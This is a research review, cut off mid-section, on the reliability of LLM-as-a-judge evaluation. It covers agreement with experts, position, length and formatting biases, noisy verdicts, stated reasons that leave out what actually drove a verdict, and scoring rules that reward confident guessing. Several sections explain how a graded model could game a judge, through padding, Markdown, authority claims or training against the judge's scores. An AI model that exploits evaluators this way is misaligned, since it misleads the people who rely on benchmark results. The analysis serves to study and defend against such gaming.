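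Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, test judges without human labels because those labels are flawed. They check whether a judge keeps its preference when two answers swap places, and whether a judge that prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. Even the best models were inconsistent in nearly a quarter of hard cases, which counts against the idea that a judge applies one standard.

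However, a consistent judge isn't necessarily valid, since one that always picked the longer answer would pass both tests. Feng and colleagues also support their method by showing that its results track LLMBar, a benchmark built on human labels, so human judgment is still used to validate the method.

### The dispute over search results

The most direct published argument between the two sides is about search engines. To test a search engine, researchers need to know which documents are relevant to each query. Since 1991, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has run an annual evaluation called TREC, in which human assessors judge relevance. One part of TREC typically takes six contractors two to four weeks. *Perspectives on Large Language Models for Relevance Judgment* (2023) presents arguments for and against giving this work to language models, and suggests a compromise.

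Upadhyay, Campos and colleagues (2024) argue in *A Large-Scale Study of Relevance Assessments with Large Language Models* that LLM judges can replace human assessors, because the purpose of relevance assessments is to rank search systems and a judge's labels produce nearly the same ranking as human labels. A judge can mislabel some documents and still rank the systems correctly, for example if it is too lenient with all of them to the same degree.

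*LLM-based Relevance Assessment Still Can't Replace Human Relevance Assessment* (Clarke and Dietz, 2024) argues that this equal treatment won't last. A judge scores documents for relevance, as a search system does, so anyone can build the judge into their system. The test then measures how closely a system copies the judge. To demonstrate this, Clarke's team entered a system designed to exploit automatic grading. It ranked 5th under the judge and 28th under human assessors.

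Clarke and Dietz also hold that only people can set the gold standard, because search engines exist to serve people. That is a good reason to care about what users need, but a paid assessor isn't the user either. Soboroff (2024), in *Don't Use LLMs to Make Relevance Judgments*, concedes that assessors are also predicting, since they decide whether a document belongs in a report they will never write.

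Soboroff, who works at NIST, separately objects that no system can score higher than the answer key. Suppose documents A, B and D are relevant to a query, but the judge marks A, B and C. A search engine that finds the right three scores 2 out of 3, while one that copies the judge scores 3 out of 3. An answer key written by people therefore limits measured performance to the human level, and if a model writes the key, better models will look worse than that model. Soboroff allows an exception for a judge with information that the graded systems lack, such as human relevance labels for the same queries. By the same logic, a judge with a reliable reference answer could grade a model more capable than itself.

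He adds that anyone who trusted a model to judge relevance would use it as the search engine. This is convincing for search, where the task is to decide which documents are relevant, but less convincing for writing or mathematics, where recognizing a good essay or proof is different from producing one. Even then, a developer can generate a thousand proofs and keep the one the judge scores highest, which makes the judge part of the system.

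The two camps overlap. Soboroff is also one of the authors of Upadhyay and colleagues' paper.

### Where the arguments conflict

In *LLM-Evaluation Tropes*, Dietz, Zendel and colleagues (2025), whose own views on judges differ, show how both sides can be right about the same judge. On the systems that teams had entered, few of which used a judge, it disagreed with human assessors about which of two systems was better in about 8% of pairs. When the researchers used the judge to reorder every system's results, the disagreement rose to 18%, even though the reordering improved the results by human standards. Using the judge as a component therefore improved the systems but made the judge less reliable for evaluating them.

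The paper's two industry cases differ in a similar way. At Canva, a design company, a language model generates a document and a query that someone might use to find it again, so the right answer is known from the start. The search system contains no language model, and later tests involve real users. Little of the relocation argument applies to this case. Valence, which offers AI coaching for workplace problems, has no known right answer to check against. It uses separate models for coaching and scoring, and compares the scores with human labels. According to the case study, using the judge as a training reward could teach the coach to produce whatever the judge scores highly.

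Most of the two sides' premises are compatible. A judge can respond to meaning and still be a proxy, and a grader that never changes its standard is also a fixed target. The two sides disagree mainly about how long people's corrections remain sufficient. If 500 human labels can validate a judge that then grades 500,000 answers, the judge has replaced nearly all the human work, though people are still needed to validate it. But once a model trains on the judge's scores, its answers change, and the 500 labels may no longer cover the mistakes that matter. If training optimizes strongly enough for those scores, people may have to keep labeling for as long as it continues.

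Many researchers favor combining LLM judges with human ones. *LLMs as Assessors* (2026) concludes that models can greatly reduce human work on search benchmarks but can't replace people. *The RAT* (2026) found that, in its setup, many noisy judge labels couldn't replace even a modest number of human ones. But adding people isn't a complete answer. Dietz and colleagues warn that people who see a model's verdict first tend to agree with it, even when it is wrong. They also note that a secret human rubric offers little protection if a language model can guess its contents.

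Experiments could settle much of this by answering the following questions:

- How closely do judges agree with experts, and do their remaining errors favor particular kinds of answers?
- When a rubric gives credit for honest uncertainty, do judges award it, or do they still prefer a confident guess?
- Do judges overlook the mistakes that they would make themselves, and do panels of different models catch them?
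- How much can a model train against a judge before its score rises without any improvement in its work?
- How many human labels does it take to validate or correct a judge, and how soon do those labels go out of date?
- Can judges with access to sources, tests or other tools find faults that people would miss?

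## How well do judges agree with experts, and which biases remain?

The best-known evidence for LLM judges comes from a 2023 study in which GPT-4 appeared to agree with people about as often as people agreed with one another. Zheng and colleagues wrote MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-part questions on subjects such as writing, math and coding, and collected answers from six models. They asked 58 people, mostly graduate students, to compare pairs of answers. On the first part of each question, GPT-4's choice matched a person's 85% of the time, while two people's choices matched 81%.

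Those figures leave out ties. When the researchers included ties, and counted GPT-4's verdict as a tie whenever it changed with the order of the answers, agreement fell sharply, to 66% between GPT-4 and people and 63% between one person and another. Even without ties, GPT-4 and the human graders agreed only about 70% of the time when two models were closely matched, but nearly always when one was far better.

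The researchers also tested whether the order of the answers biased the judges. They asked GPT-3.5 each question twice to get two similar answers, then showed each pair to the judges in both orders. GPT-4 gave the same verdict in both orders in 65% of cases, GPT-3.5 in 46% and Claude-v1 in only 24%, mostly because Claude-v1 kept choosing whichever answer came first. The test was hard, since even people couldn't always tell the two answers apart. GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 also favored the padded lists, and GPT-4 seemed to favor its own answers, though the data were too limited to be sure.

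### Why 85% agreement can mean a kappa of 0.5

In spring 2026, Norman and colleagues ran a much larger comparison, with 21 judges from nine providers, three benchmarks and about 541,000 judgments. On MT-Bench, Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest kappa, at 0.511, although it matched 84.9% of the human labels exactly. All 21 judges had a gap of 34 to 41 points between exact match and kappa. The researchers call this gap "kappa deflation" and attribute it to chance agreement.

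Chance can't account for all of it. An MT-Bench comparison has three possible labels (A, B or tie), and Norman and colleagues put chance agreement at about one-third. An exact match of 0.849 would then give a kappa of

(0.849 − 0.333) / (1 − 0.333) ≈ 0.77

The rest of the gap seems to come from ties. Exact match leaves out every comparison that the human called a tie, while kappa uses all three labels. A kappa of 0.511 implies that the judge and the human gave the same label about 67% of the time when ties are included, close to the 66% from 2023. Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, scored ties as ordinary labels on 400 MT-Bench comparisons and found 65% agreement for GPT-4o. Norman and colleagues' figure for the same model, without ties, is 83%.

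RewardBench, another of their benchmarks, can serve as a check because each of its pairs has one chosen answer, one rejected answer and no ties. Gemini 3.1 Pro's exact match there was 0.956. If chance agreement is one-half, kappa should be about 0.91, and they report 0.898.

A kappa of 0.5 on MT-Bench is low mostly because judges and people often disagree about whether two answers are equally good. It doesn't mean that the judge is guessing half the time. The human graders of 2023, who agreed with one another 63% of the time with ties included, would have a kappa of about 0.45 by the same calculation. Disagreeing about ties is a milder error than picking the worse answer, but it still matters on a leaderboard where many models have similar scores.

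### Matching preferences and spotting errors

MT-Bench labels record what people preferred. JudgeBench, the third benchmark in the study, has 350 items in areas such as math and coding, and its labels record which answer is objectively correct. The judges look very different on it:

| Judge | MT-Bench exact match | MT-Bench kappa | JudgeBench exact match | JudgeBench kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
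| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.848 | 0.489 | 0.956 | 0.875 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.849 | 0.511 | 0.964 | 0.841 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.836 | 0.457 | 0.812 | 0.606 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.830 | 0.451 | 0.751 | 0.487 |
| GPT-4o | 0.832 | 0.451 | 0.667 | 0.309 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.841 | 0.465 | 0.664 | 0.283 |

On MT-Bench, GPT-4o is less than two points behind Claude Opus 4.6 in exact match. On JudgeBench, where random guessing would be right half the time, GPT-4o picks the correct answer about two-thirds of the time and Opus about 96% of the time. The three OpenAI models in the table were released over nearly two years, during which their MT-Bench scores hardly changed but their JudgeBench kappa doubled.

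Across all 21 judges, kappa varies by 13.5 points on MT-Bench and by 60 on JudgeBench. Rankings therefore don't carry over from one benchmark to another. Llama 3.3 70B falls from 5th to 20th, and MiniMax M2.7 rises from 17th to 5th, but Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 rank near the top on all three benchmarks.

People often prefer wrong answers that sound right, and a judge can match those preferences without being able to tell which answer is correct. A developer who validated GPT-4o against human preferences would conclude that it was about as good as any judge available, without having tested whether it can identify correct answers.

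The newer models may be better than these figures suggest, because Norman and colleagues turned off or limited the models' built-in reasoning where they could to keep conditions comparable. They don't claim that their results hold with reasoning on. Even so, two judges came close to perfect on JudgeBench. The best judges now seem very good when an answer is definitely right or wrong and the question is within their ability.

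### How much agreement is possible?

Many real tasks have no single right answer, and experts disagree when grading them. OpenAI's *GDPval* benchmark (Patwardhan, Dias et al., 2025) tests models on tasks from 44 occupations, such as preparing a slide deck or a spreadsheet, that take a professional seven hours on average. Experts in the same occupation grade the work by comparing unlabeled pieces, and each comparison takes more than an hour. OpenAI also trained a model to make these comparisons. It agreed with the experts 66% of the time, while the experts agreed with one another 71% of the time.

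It is tempting to read 71% as a ceiling and conclude that the grader is almost there. A simple model suggests otherwise. Suppose that each comparison has a verdict that most experts would reach, and that each expert independently reaches it with probability a. Two experts agree when both reach it or both miss it, so

a² + (1 − a)² = 0.71

which gives a ≈ 0.82. If the grader reaches the same verdict with probability g, its agreement with an expert is

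ga + (1 − g)(1 − a) = 0.66

which gives g ≈ 0.75. On these assumptions, which ignore ties, an expert is wrong about 18% of the time and the grader about 25%. The five-point gap in agreement hides a larger gap in accuracy. A perfect grader would match an individual expert 82% of the time, well above the supposed ceiling.

A judge can agree with people more than they agree with one another, as GPT-4 did in 2023, because each person has quirks and a judge that stays close to the typical verdict avoids most of them. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) reports this result on a set of answers to technical questions, where the best judge had a kappa of 0.62 with human labels, compared with 0.56 between humans. But on PandaLM, a broader set of pairwise comparisons, the best judge reached 0.75, compared with 0.92 between humans.

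OpenAI calls its grader experimental, says it isn't a full substitute for experts, and still recommends human grading. The agreement figure alone can't show whether the grader's remaining errors are random or come from a bias that a developer could exploit, such as preferring polished formatting to correct figures. The GDPval experts also cared about layout and style, so a grader would have to give formatting some weight, but not too much.

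### Why a repeatable judge can still be biased

To measure position bias, Norman and colleagues showed judges each pair of MT-Bench answers in both orders and calculated how often the first answer won. The bias is the distance between that share and one-half. It ranged from 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.192 for Qwen 3 8B, a small open model that favored one position by roughly 69 to 31.

Qwen 3 8B was also the most repeatable judge in the study. Its verdicts on identical prompts had a reliability of 0.992, where 1 means they never change. A judge can be both repeatable and biased, because a repeat test detects only noise. The same bias affects every run, so averaging a hundred runs would make the estimate more precise without removing it.

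The table below compares repeatability and position bias on MT-Bench with the share of verdicts that changed when the answers swapped places.

| Judge | Repeatability, MT-Bench | Position bias, MT-Bench | Changed with order, MT-Bench | Changed with order, JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.992 | 0.192 | 18.9% | 36.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.988 | 0.125 | 12.2% | 21.9% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.959 | 0.047 | 12.7% | 38.0% |
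| MiniMax M2.7 | 0.888 | 0.020 | 18.1% | 15.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.958 | 0.004 | 3.8% | 2.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.977 | 0.038 | 3.5% | 2.0% |

MiniMax M2.7 has little position bias on average, but its verdict changed about as often as Qwen's when the order was swapped. The changes went in both directions and nearly canceled out. Some were probably noise, since MiniMax's verdicts are less repeatable. A low average bias therefore doesn't mean order has no effect on individual verdicts.

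For most judges, answer order had a larger effect on JudgeBench than on MT-Bench, and the median rate of changed verdicts rose from 9% to 17%. This is probably because a judge that can't tell which answer is correct has little to go on except superficial cues. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which usually can tell, changed fewer verdicts on JudgeBench than on MT-Bench.

Position bias is a nuisance, but a model usually can't exploit it, because the evaluator decides which answer comes first and can run both orders. The model does control the length and appearance of its answer.

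### The dispute over length and style

On length, the two main studies from 2026 seem to contradict each other. Norman and colleagues correlated the difference in length between two answers with the judge's verdict and found less than 0.011 for every judge. Soumik found strong preferences for longer answers in some judges and none in others. The choice of models can't explain this, because all five of Soumik's judges were also among Norman and colleagues' 21:

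| Judge | Length correlation, natural pairs (Norman and colleagues) | Length bias, padded pairs (Soumik) | Style bias (Soumik) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.001 | +0.44 | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.003 | +0.40 | +0.76 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.001 | +0.24 | +0.72 |
| GPT-4o | 0.003 | −0.04 | +0.10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.004 | −0.12 | +0.68 |

The two studies measured different things. Norman and colleagues used natural pairs, in which two models had each written an answer. Soumik paired each of 50 answers with a version that a model had expanded to nearly three times the length without adding facts. An unbiased judge should call each of these pairs a tie, so the bias score is the share of verdicts for the longer version minus the share for the shorter one.

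Suppose a judge picks the better answer, and picks the longer one only when the two are equally good. If 50 of 1,000 natural pairs are equally good, and longer answers are otherwise no better or worse, length decides only those 50 verdicts and the correlation is at most about 0.05. On 50 padded pairs, the same judge picks the longer answer every time, which gives a length bias of +1. Natural pairs show how much length affects the results when nobody is trying to exploit it, while padded pairs come closer to showing what a model could gain by padding, which is what matters for the evaluation asymmetry.

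Norman and colleagues' correlations still look suspiciously small. With 2,391 comparisons, chance alone would typically produce correlations of 0.01 to 0.02, positive or negative, but 17 of the 21 are below 0.005. The 21 figures aren't independent, because the judges saw the same pairs, but the calculation may still be canceling a real effect, perhaps through how it combines the two orders. Such mistakes are easy to make. Soumik had to correct an earlier analysis that confused the effect of length with the effect of position, because the longer answer came first in 34 of the 50 pairs.

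A score of +0.40 in Soumik's test measures how often a judge prefers the longer of two otherwise equivalent answers, but it is little evidence of how strong that preference is. A real difference in quality might easily outweigh it. In a second test, Soumik cut 25 thorough answers to about 40% of their length, and the judges chose the complete version in 88% to 100% of cases. The samples are also small. Claude Sonnet 4's −0.12 is a net difference of six pairs in 50, which could be due to chance. The evidence that judges differ in how much they favor padding is therefore stronger than the evidence that any of them dislikes it.

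The findings on style don't conflict, because Norman and colleagues didn't measure style. Soumik gave judges the same content as plain prose and in Markdown, with headings, bullet points and bold text. Four of the five judges strongly preferred the Markdown, even after Soumik balanced the order in which the two versions appeared. To check whether Markdown was simply easier to read, two people compared 30 pairs. They chose Markdown 57% of the time, while those four judges chose it 73% to 97% of the time. The fifth judge, GPT-4o, was close to the human figure at 53%.

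For the judges at the top of the range, the gap is too large to dismiss easily, even though two people and 30 pairs are a weak standard and other readers might like bullet points more. Formatting is also about the easiest thing for a model to change, since adding a heading takes no extra knowledge.

Controlled pairs can also make a bias look too small. Soumik tested position bias with two identical answers and found a bias of at most 0.04 in any judge. One of those judges, Gemini 2.5 Flash, scored 0.125 in Norman and colleagues' test on natural pairs. A judge that sees the same text twice can call a tie, but when the answers differ and neither is obviously better, it has to choose, and position may affect the choice. The two studies also used different prompts and settings, which may explain part of the difference.

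LLMBar was designed to test whether judges prefer a superficially appealing answer to a better one. In each of the pairs that Soumik used, one answer is clearly better and the other has attractive but irrelevant features. With a basic prompt, the five judges chose the better answer between 67% and 84% of the time, so they do respond to quality, but surface features still mislead them fairly often.

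### Verdicts that change from run to run

LLM judges can also give different verdicts when they judge the same pair of answers repeatedly. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) had two small OpenAI models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, compare 29 pairs of answers 50 times each. On average, 13.6% of verdicts differed from the judge's most common verdict on that pair.

The figure varied widely between pairs. The median was 4% with one judge and 6% with the other, but more than a quarter of pairs exceeded 20%. One reached 56%, which is possible because the judge could also declare a tie. Yagubyan deliberately chose pairs of answers with close scores, averaging 9.3 and 9.4 out of 10, so most benchmarks should be more stable.

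Some of the instability also came from the settings. The main test used a temperature of 1, which lets a model vary its wording from run to run. It also shuffled the order of the answers, so some of the changes may be position effects. At temperature 0, which is meant to remove the randomness, the rates fell to 2.8% and 7.9%, which are low but still noticeable.

Ayyagari (2026), in *Pinned and Still Unstable*, tested how this noise affects leaderboards. Four judges graded ten models at temperature 0, and Ayyagari repeated everything ten times. Claude Haiku 4.5 changed 0.13% of its verdicts on ArenaHard, while Claude Sonnet 4.5, the least stable judge, changed up to 9.7%. The main judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, changed about 5% of its verdicts, but its top-ranked models were the same in every run. The two Sonnet judges were noisier, and their top three or top five differed in about half of the comparisons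 between runs. The randomness that remains at temperature 0 may come from rounding differences when cloud servers process many requests together, though the experiment didn't test this.

Even with a stable judge, about half of neighboring leaderboard positions were too close to separate. Ayyagari attributes this mainly to the limited number of prompts, so removing the judge's randomness would not solve the problem.

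Noise of this kind is a much smaller threat than a bias toward Markdown, because it doesn't favor any type of answer and mostly averages out. A developer could still exploit it by running the judge several times and publishing the best result, much as developers can benefit from luck when they test many variants on Chatbot Arena.

The effects of prompt wording are harder to average out. In a test of only ten questions, Yagubyan reworded the judge's instructions without changing their meaning, and the most common verdict changed in 5 of 20 cases. More runs with the same wording wouldn't have revealed this problem.

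### Reasons that leave out the real cause

Zheng and colleagues listed explanations as one of the two main benefits of LLM judges, since a person can check whether a judge's reasons make sense. When graders in the MT-Bench study disagreed with GPT-4, the researchers showed them its reasoning. The graders called it reasonable in 75% of these cases and were willing to change their own verdict in 34%.

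But a judge's stated reasons may not be what decided its verdict. *The Silent Judge* (Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah, 2025) falsely labelled one answer in each pair as written in 2025 and the other as written in 1950, and kept everything else the same. On 100 pairs of explanations from an online forum, GPT-4o chose the first answer 72% of the time when it was labelled 2025 and 42% of the time when it was labelled 1950. The same swap changed Gemini 2.5 Flash's rate by 16 percentage points.

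Labels about the author also affected the judges' choices. GPT-4o chose the first answer 18 points more often when the labels credited it to an expert and the other to an unknown source than when the labels were swapped. On short stories, Gemini 2.5 Flash shifted by 22 points toward the story credited to a human over the one credited to a language model. In all these tests, the labels did not appear in either judge's reasons, which were about clarity, fluency and completeness instead.

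The date of an explanation can matter, because one from 1950 may be outdated, but a judge that used the date for that reason could have said so. The date is much harder to defend as a reason for preferring a short story. *The Judge Who Never Admits* (Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up with six judges, found that two open models, Gemma 3 27B and Qwen3 235B, did mention the dates in 46% and 57% of their reasons on the forum questions. Their verdicts still shifted by 37 and 32 points. On stories, the two models almost never mentioned the dates, but their verdicts shifted by about 30 points.

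Judges of code have a similar weakness, even though code either works or doesn't. In *Bias in the Loop*, Zhao, Esmaeili and Fard (2026) had judges choose between a good and a bad piece of code, and added cues to the prompt, such as an appeal to authority or a claim that one version had been refined. Several cues raised accuracy when they favored the good code and lowered it when they favored the bad code. A distracting cue lowered one GPT-based judge's accuracy on software tests from 77.5% to 62.5%.

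In these experiments, the researchers wrote the labels and cues. A graded model usually controls only its own answer within the judge's prompt, but it can claim there that its solution is new, expert or carefully revised. Neither group tested whether such claims work as well as labels do, but a model could easily try them. One way to test for the problem is to change only the suspected cue and see whether the verdict changes. This is more reliable than reading the judge's reasons, which would be a poor way to catch it.

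### Does a stronger judge solve the problem?

Yang and colleagues studied what happens when a developer replaces one judge with another. They compared four sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3 model, from 1.7 billion to 32 billion parameters, and four successive releases of MiniMax's M2 model. On LLMBar, swapping the order of the answers changed the smallest Qwen3 judge's verdict in 32% of cases and the MiniMax judges' verdicts in 12% to 15%. The measured bias toward answers padded with harmless filler was 0.547 for the smallest Qwen3 judge and about 0.13 for the MiniMax judges.

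Across the eight judges, accuracy on LLMBar and sensitivity to order had a correlation of −0.96, so the more accurate judges had much less order bias. The result comes from one dataset and two model families, and it doesn't show that improving a judge's accuracy reduces the bias. The bias also didn't fall steadily with newer releases. MiniMax M2.7, the newest of the four MiniMax releases, changed 14.7% of its verdicts when the order changed, the highest rate among the MiniMax models.

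A larger or newer judge wasn't always more accurate. Accuracy on LLMBar rose from 46%, slightly worse than guessing, with the smallest Qwen3 to 68% with the largest. But it fell from 78% to 77% on PandaLM and from 60% to 53% on the technical questions, though both drops are small enough to be due to chance. Between consecutive MiniMax releases, accuracy didn't change by a statistically significant amount on any dataset.

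Replacing the judge can also change which model wins. On ArenaHard, Ayyagari found that Gemini 2.5 Pro and the two Claude Sonnet judges put 18% to 29% of model pairs in opposite orders, though a length limit that cut off longer answers may explain some of the disagreement. Ayyagari also listed 15 pairs in which one model was expected to beat the other, for instance because it was a newer or more expensive version. Gemini 2.5 Pro confirmed 12 of these expected results in every run, but only 8 were confirmed by every judge that graded them.

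## Do LLM judges stop rewarding confident guesses?

Even a judge that never misreads an answer will encourage guessing if the scoring rule does. OpenAI's 2025 preprint on hallucination reviewed ten popular benchmarks, four of which use language models to grade at least some answers. Three of those four give no credit for "I don't know", so guessing is still the better strategy, as it is with an answer key. Removing that incentive requires a different scoring rule and a judge that applies it correctly.

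### How a three-way grader works

The simplest change is to add a third grade for abstentions. SimpleQA, the set of short questions on which o4-mini mostly guessed and GPT-5-mini mostly abstained, has such a grade. In *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*, Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) gave ChatGPT each question, the reference answer and the model's answer, and had it grade the model's answer as correct, incorrect or not attempted. An answer is correct if it contains the whole reference answer and nothing that contradicts it. It is incorrect if any part contradicts the reference answer, "even if the contradiction is hedged". Any other answer counts as not attempted.

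The prompt includes worked examples. One question asks for the names of Barack Obama's children, and the reference answer is "Malia and Sasha". In shortened form, some of the examples are:

| Answer | Grade |
|---|---|
| Most people would say Malia and Sasha, but I'm not sure | Correct |
| Malia, Sasha and Susan | Incorrect |
| It may be James, but please check | Incorrect |
| Malia | Incorrect |
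| He has two children. One is Malia, but I'm not sure about the other | Not attempted |
| I don't know | Not attempted |

Under these rules, hedging doesn't change the grade of an answer, whether it is right or wrong. Admitting ignorance can, since "Malia" alone is graded incorrect but "Malia, and I'm not sure about the other" isn't. The rules are less helpful for a model that answers "James, but please check", which gets the same grade as one that states James as a fact.

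ChatGPT seems to have applied the rules well. Wei and colleagues read 300 graded answers, 100 from each category, and disagreed with two of the grades. They also had a person answer 1,000 of the questions and ran those answers through the grader. It rejected 56, of which 15 were correct, so its false rejection rate was about 1.6%. They assumed that the other 944 answers were all correct.

The grading prompt still handles some numerical answers poorly. If the reference answer is "120k", then "100k" is graded incorrect but "around 100k" is graded not attempted, so a model can avoid an error by being vague. The prompt also requires numbers to be correct to the last significant figure, yet one of its examples accepts 1.75 metres when the reference answer is 1.73. *SimpleQA Verified* (2025) revises the prompt to rely on an explicit range in the reference answer instead.

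Other three-way graders define their categories differently. *Cortex* (2026), a paper on storing context in a model's parameters, uses a grader that counts incomplete answers as incorrect, which could penalize the honest half-answer about Malia. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) instructs its grader to ignore any linguistic cues in the answer and to treat even a random guess as an attempt. Abstentions can also be hard to recognize when models phrase them in their own way. In *AbstentionBench* (2025), a small judge, Llama 3.1 8B, was 88% accurate at detecting them in a hand-labeled sample.

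The three grades still have to be combined into one score, and this step can reward bluffing again. Wei and colleagues report an F-score, which is the harmonic mean of the share of all questions the model got right and the share of attempted questions it got right. They point out that guessing is always worthwhile under this measure when the model is at least 50% sure. By our calculation, the break-even point is even lower, at about half the model's current F-score. GPT-4o had an F-score of 38.4, so it would gain from any guess with more than about a 19% chance of being right.

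The way errors are scored affects the ranking. GPT-4o got 38.2% of the questions right and 60.8% wrong, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet got 28.9% right and 36.1% wrong and did not answer the rest. GPT-4o has the higher F-score, 38.4 to 35.0. If each right answer added a point and each wrong answer subtracted one, Claude would rank higher, with about −7 points per hundred questions to GPT-4o's −23. Wei and colleagues recommend a fixed penalty of this kind to anyone willing to choose its size.

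### What a lenient judge does to the incentive

Suppose that the scoring rule is sound but the judge makes mistakes. The following arithmetic is our own. An accepted answer earns 1 point, a rejected answer earns 0 and an abstention earns t. With a perfect judge, a guess is worth making when its chance of being right is above t. Now let the judge accept wrong answers with probability a and reject right ones with probability b. A guess with probability p of being right earns, on average,

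p(1 − b) + (1 − p)a

which is more than t when

p > (t − a) / (1 − a − b)

as long as a and b add up to less than 1. The table gives this threshold for a judge that rejects 5% of right answers.

| Wrong answers accepted | Threshold if abstaining earns 0.5 | Threshold if abstaining earns 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.53 | 0.79 |
| 10% | 0.47 | 0.76 |
| 20% | 0.40 | 0.73 |
| 30% | 0.31 | 0.69 |
| 50% | 0.00 | 0.56 |

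Lenient judges reward bluffing again. The rule in the middle column is meant to discourage any answer that is more likely wrong than right, but if the judge accepts 30% of wrong answers, a model that is only 31% sure should answer. If the judge accepts half of them, a guess with no chance of being right scores as well on average as "I don't know". Giving more credit for abstaining partly offsets this leniency, as the last column shows.

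A judge's overall accuracy is a poor measure of this effect. When abstaining earns 0.5, a judge that makes both kinds of mistake equally often leaves the confidence threshold for answering at exactly 0.5, whether it errs 2% of the time or 20%. The threshold falls, which encourages guessing, when the judge accepts wrong answers more often than it rejects right ones. Models' wrong answers tend to be plausible, so a test on obviously wrong ones would underestimate how often the judge accepts wrong answers in practice.

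Misread abstentions have a similar effect. If the judge marked 12% of abstentions as wrong, "I don't know" would be worth 0.44 points on average instead of 0.5, and the threshold in the first row would drop from 0.53 to 0.46.

According to a note to the list of benchmarks in OpenAI's preprint, "incorrect bluffs may occasionally be scored as correct" when language models do the grading. The note cites evidence that judges sometimes accept long wrong answers even in mathematics, and adds that this can encourage hallucination in subjects with objective answers. The preprint gives no figure for how often this happens. Guessing already raises scores on most of these benchmarks, so a lenient judge adds to an existing incentive. It would do more harm on a benchmark whose scoring rule discouraged guessing.

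### Do judges mark down hedged answers?

A judge's error rates sometimes depend on how an answer is worded, although the arithmetic assumes they don't. In *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2024) took answers to factual questions and added either confident phrases such as "I am confident that" or hedges such as "I'm not sure, but", without changing the facts. Five judges then marked each version correct or incorrect against a reference answer. The table below shows the results for GPT-4o as the judge of 844 right and 156 wrong answers from GPT-4. The last column uses our formula with 0.5 points for abstaining.

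| Wording | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Threshold for guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 92.7% | 17.9% | 0.43 |
| Confident | 91.2% | 16.7% | 0.45 |
| Hedged | 73.7% | 11.4% | 0.62 |

As a judge, GPT-4o was slightly less likely to accept answers with confident phrases and much less likely to accept answers that expressed doubt. It penalized hedging in both right and wrong answers, so a model trained on this judge's verdicts would learn to state its guesses without hedging.

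The size of the effect varied widely with the judge and with the chatbot that wrote the answers. Llama 3 8B accepted 95.0% of the plain correct answers but only 47.8% of the hedged ones. Llama 3 70B's acceptance rate dropped by 3 points, and GPT-4 Turbo accepted slightly more of the hedged answers than of the plain ones. GPT-4o's drop was 19 points on one chatbot's answers and 6.6 points on another's.

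Lee and colleagues also gave 100 of the answers in each wording to human graders, who had the reference answers too. The graders' verdicts matched the benchmark's labels 87.3% of the time for both plain and confident answers and 87.0% for hedged ones, so the graders evidently ignored the hedges. Their disagreement with about one label in eight suggests that some of the "wrong" answers GPT-4o accepted were defensible and that the thresholds in the table are rough. But doubtful labels can't explain the effect of hedging, because the facts in each answer stayed the same across wordings.

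People may resist confident wording mainly when they are given the correct answer. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) found that participants relied too much on confidently worded answers in every language tested. Hosking and colleagues' crowdworkers, who had to look facts up, also missed most of the errors in assertive text. GPT-4o is in one way more worrying than these people, because hedging affected its verdict even though it had the reference answer.

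The judges had only two labels to choose from, though, and GPT-4o may have treated "I cannot provide a definitive answer, but..." as a kind of abstention. A prompt like SimpleQA's, which includes an example of a hedged but correct answer, might remove some of the effect. Lee and colleagues tried several prompting methods, which helped but didn't solve the problem.

In a separate test, Llama 3 70B compared answers from a stronger and a weaker GPT model. The stronger model won 58.6% of the comparisons, but only 22.8% after the researchers added hedges to its answers. This drop probably overstates how much the judge would penalize an honest model, because a well-calibrated model would hedge only when it was unsure. A reader also has some reason to prefer a plain answer to one that hedges about everything.

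Newer judges do much better on a similar test. In *The Judge Can Debias Itself*, Yin, Wu and colleagues (2026) made 500 pairs of answers to questions about common misconceptions. In each pair, the wrong answer used phrases like "It is definitively established that", and the right one used phrases like "It is possible that". Claude Opus 4.6 chose the right answer 99.0% of the time, and the open models gpt-oss-120b and Gemma 4 26B did so 92.4% and 92.8% of the time.

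Fake evidence worked better than a confident tone. When the wrong answer came with made-up citations and scholarly jargon, the results were:

| Judge | Standard prompt | Judge reviews its own verdict | Warning in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.8% | 84.4% | 90.6% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 71.2% | 82.4% | 82.8% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 51.0% | 65.6% | 74.8% |

Warning the judge about fake authority before it decided helped more than asking it afterward to look for bias in its verdict. Of the 106 pairs that Opus first got wrong, the warning fixed 62 and the review fixed 28. In a typical failed review, Opus identified the citation as fabricated and the claim as false, but still judged its verdict unbiased.

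These judges had no reference answer, but the questions come from TruthfulQA, a public benchmark from 2022, so a strong model may already know the answers. The 99% figure is good evidence that Opus 4.6 doesn't prefer a confident falsehood to a hedged truth when it can recognize which is true, but weaker evidence about questions it can't answer itself. Every pair also contained a right answer, so the test doesn't show whether a judge would prefer "I don't know" to a confident mistake.

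Open-ended questions have no reference answer to check a response against. *I Think, Therefore I Am Under-Qualified?* (2025) describes two Llama models grading job interview answers. One candidate, asked how they balance speed and accuracy, said they try to get the solution right before making it faster. Llama 3.3 70B gave this answer a score of 2. The paper attributes the score to the tentative "I try to", but the judge's stated reason was that the answer was too general, which is a fair criticism.

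### When a model also writes the rubric

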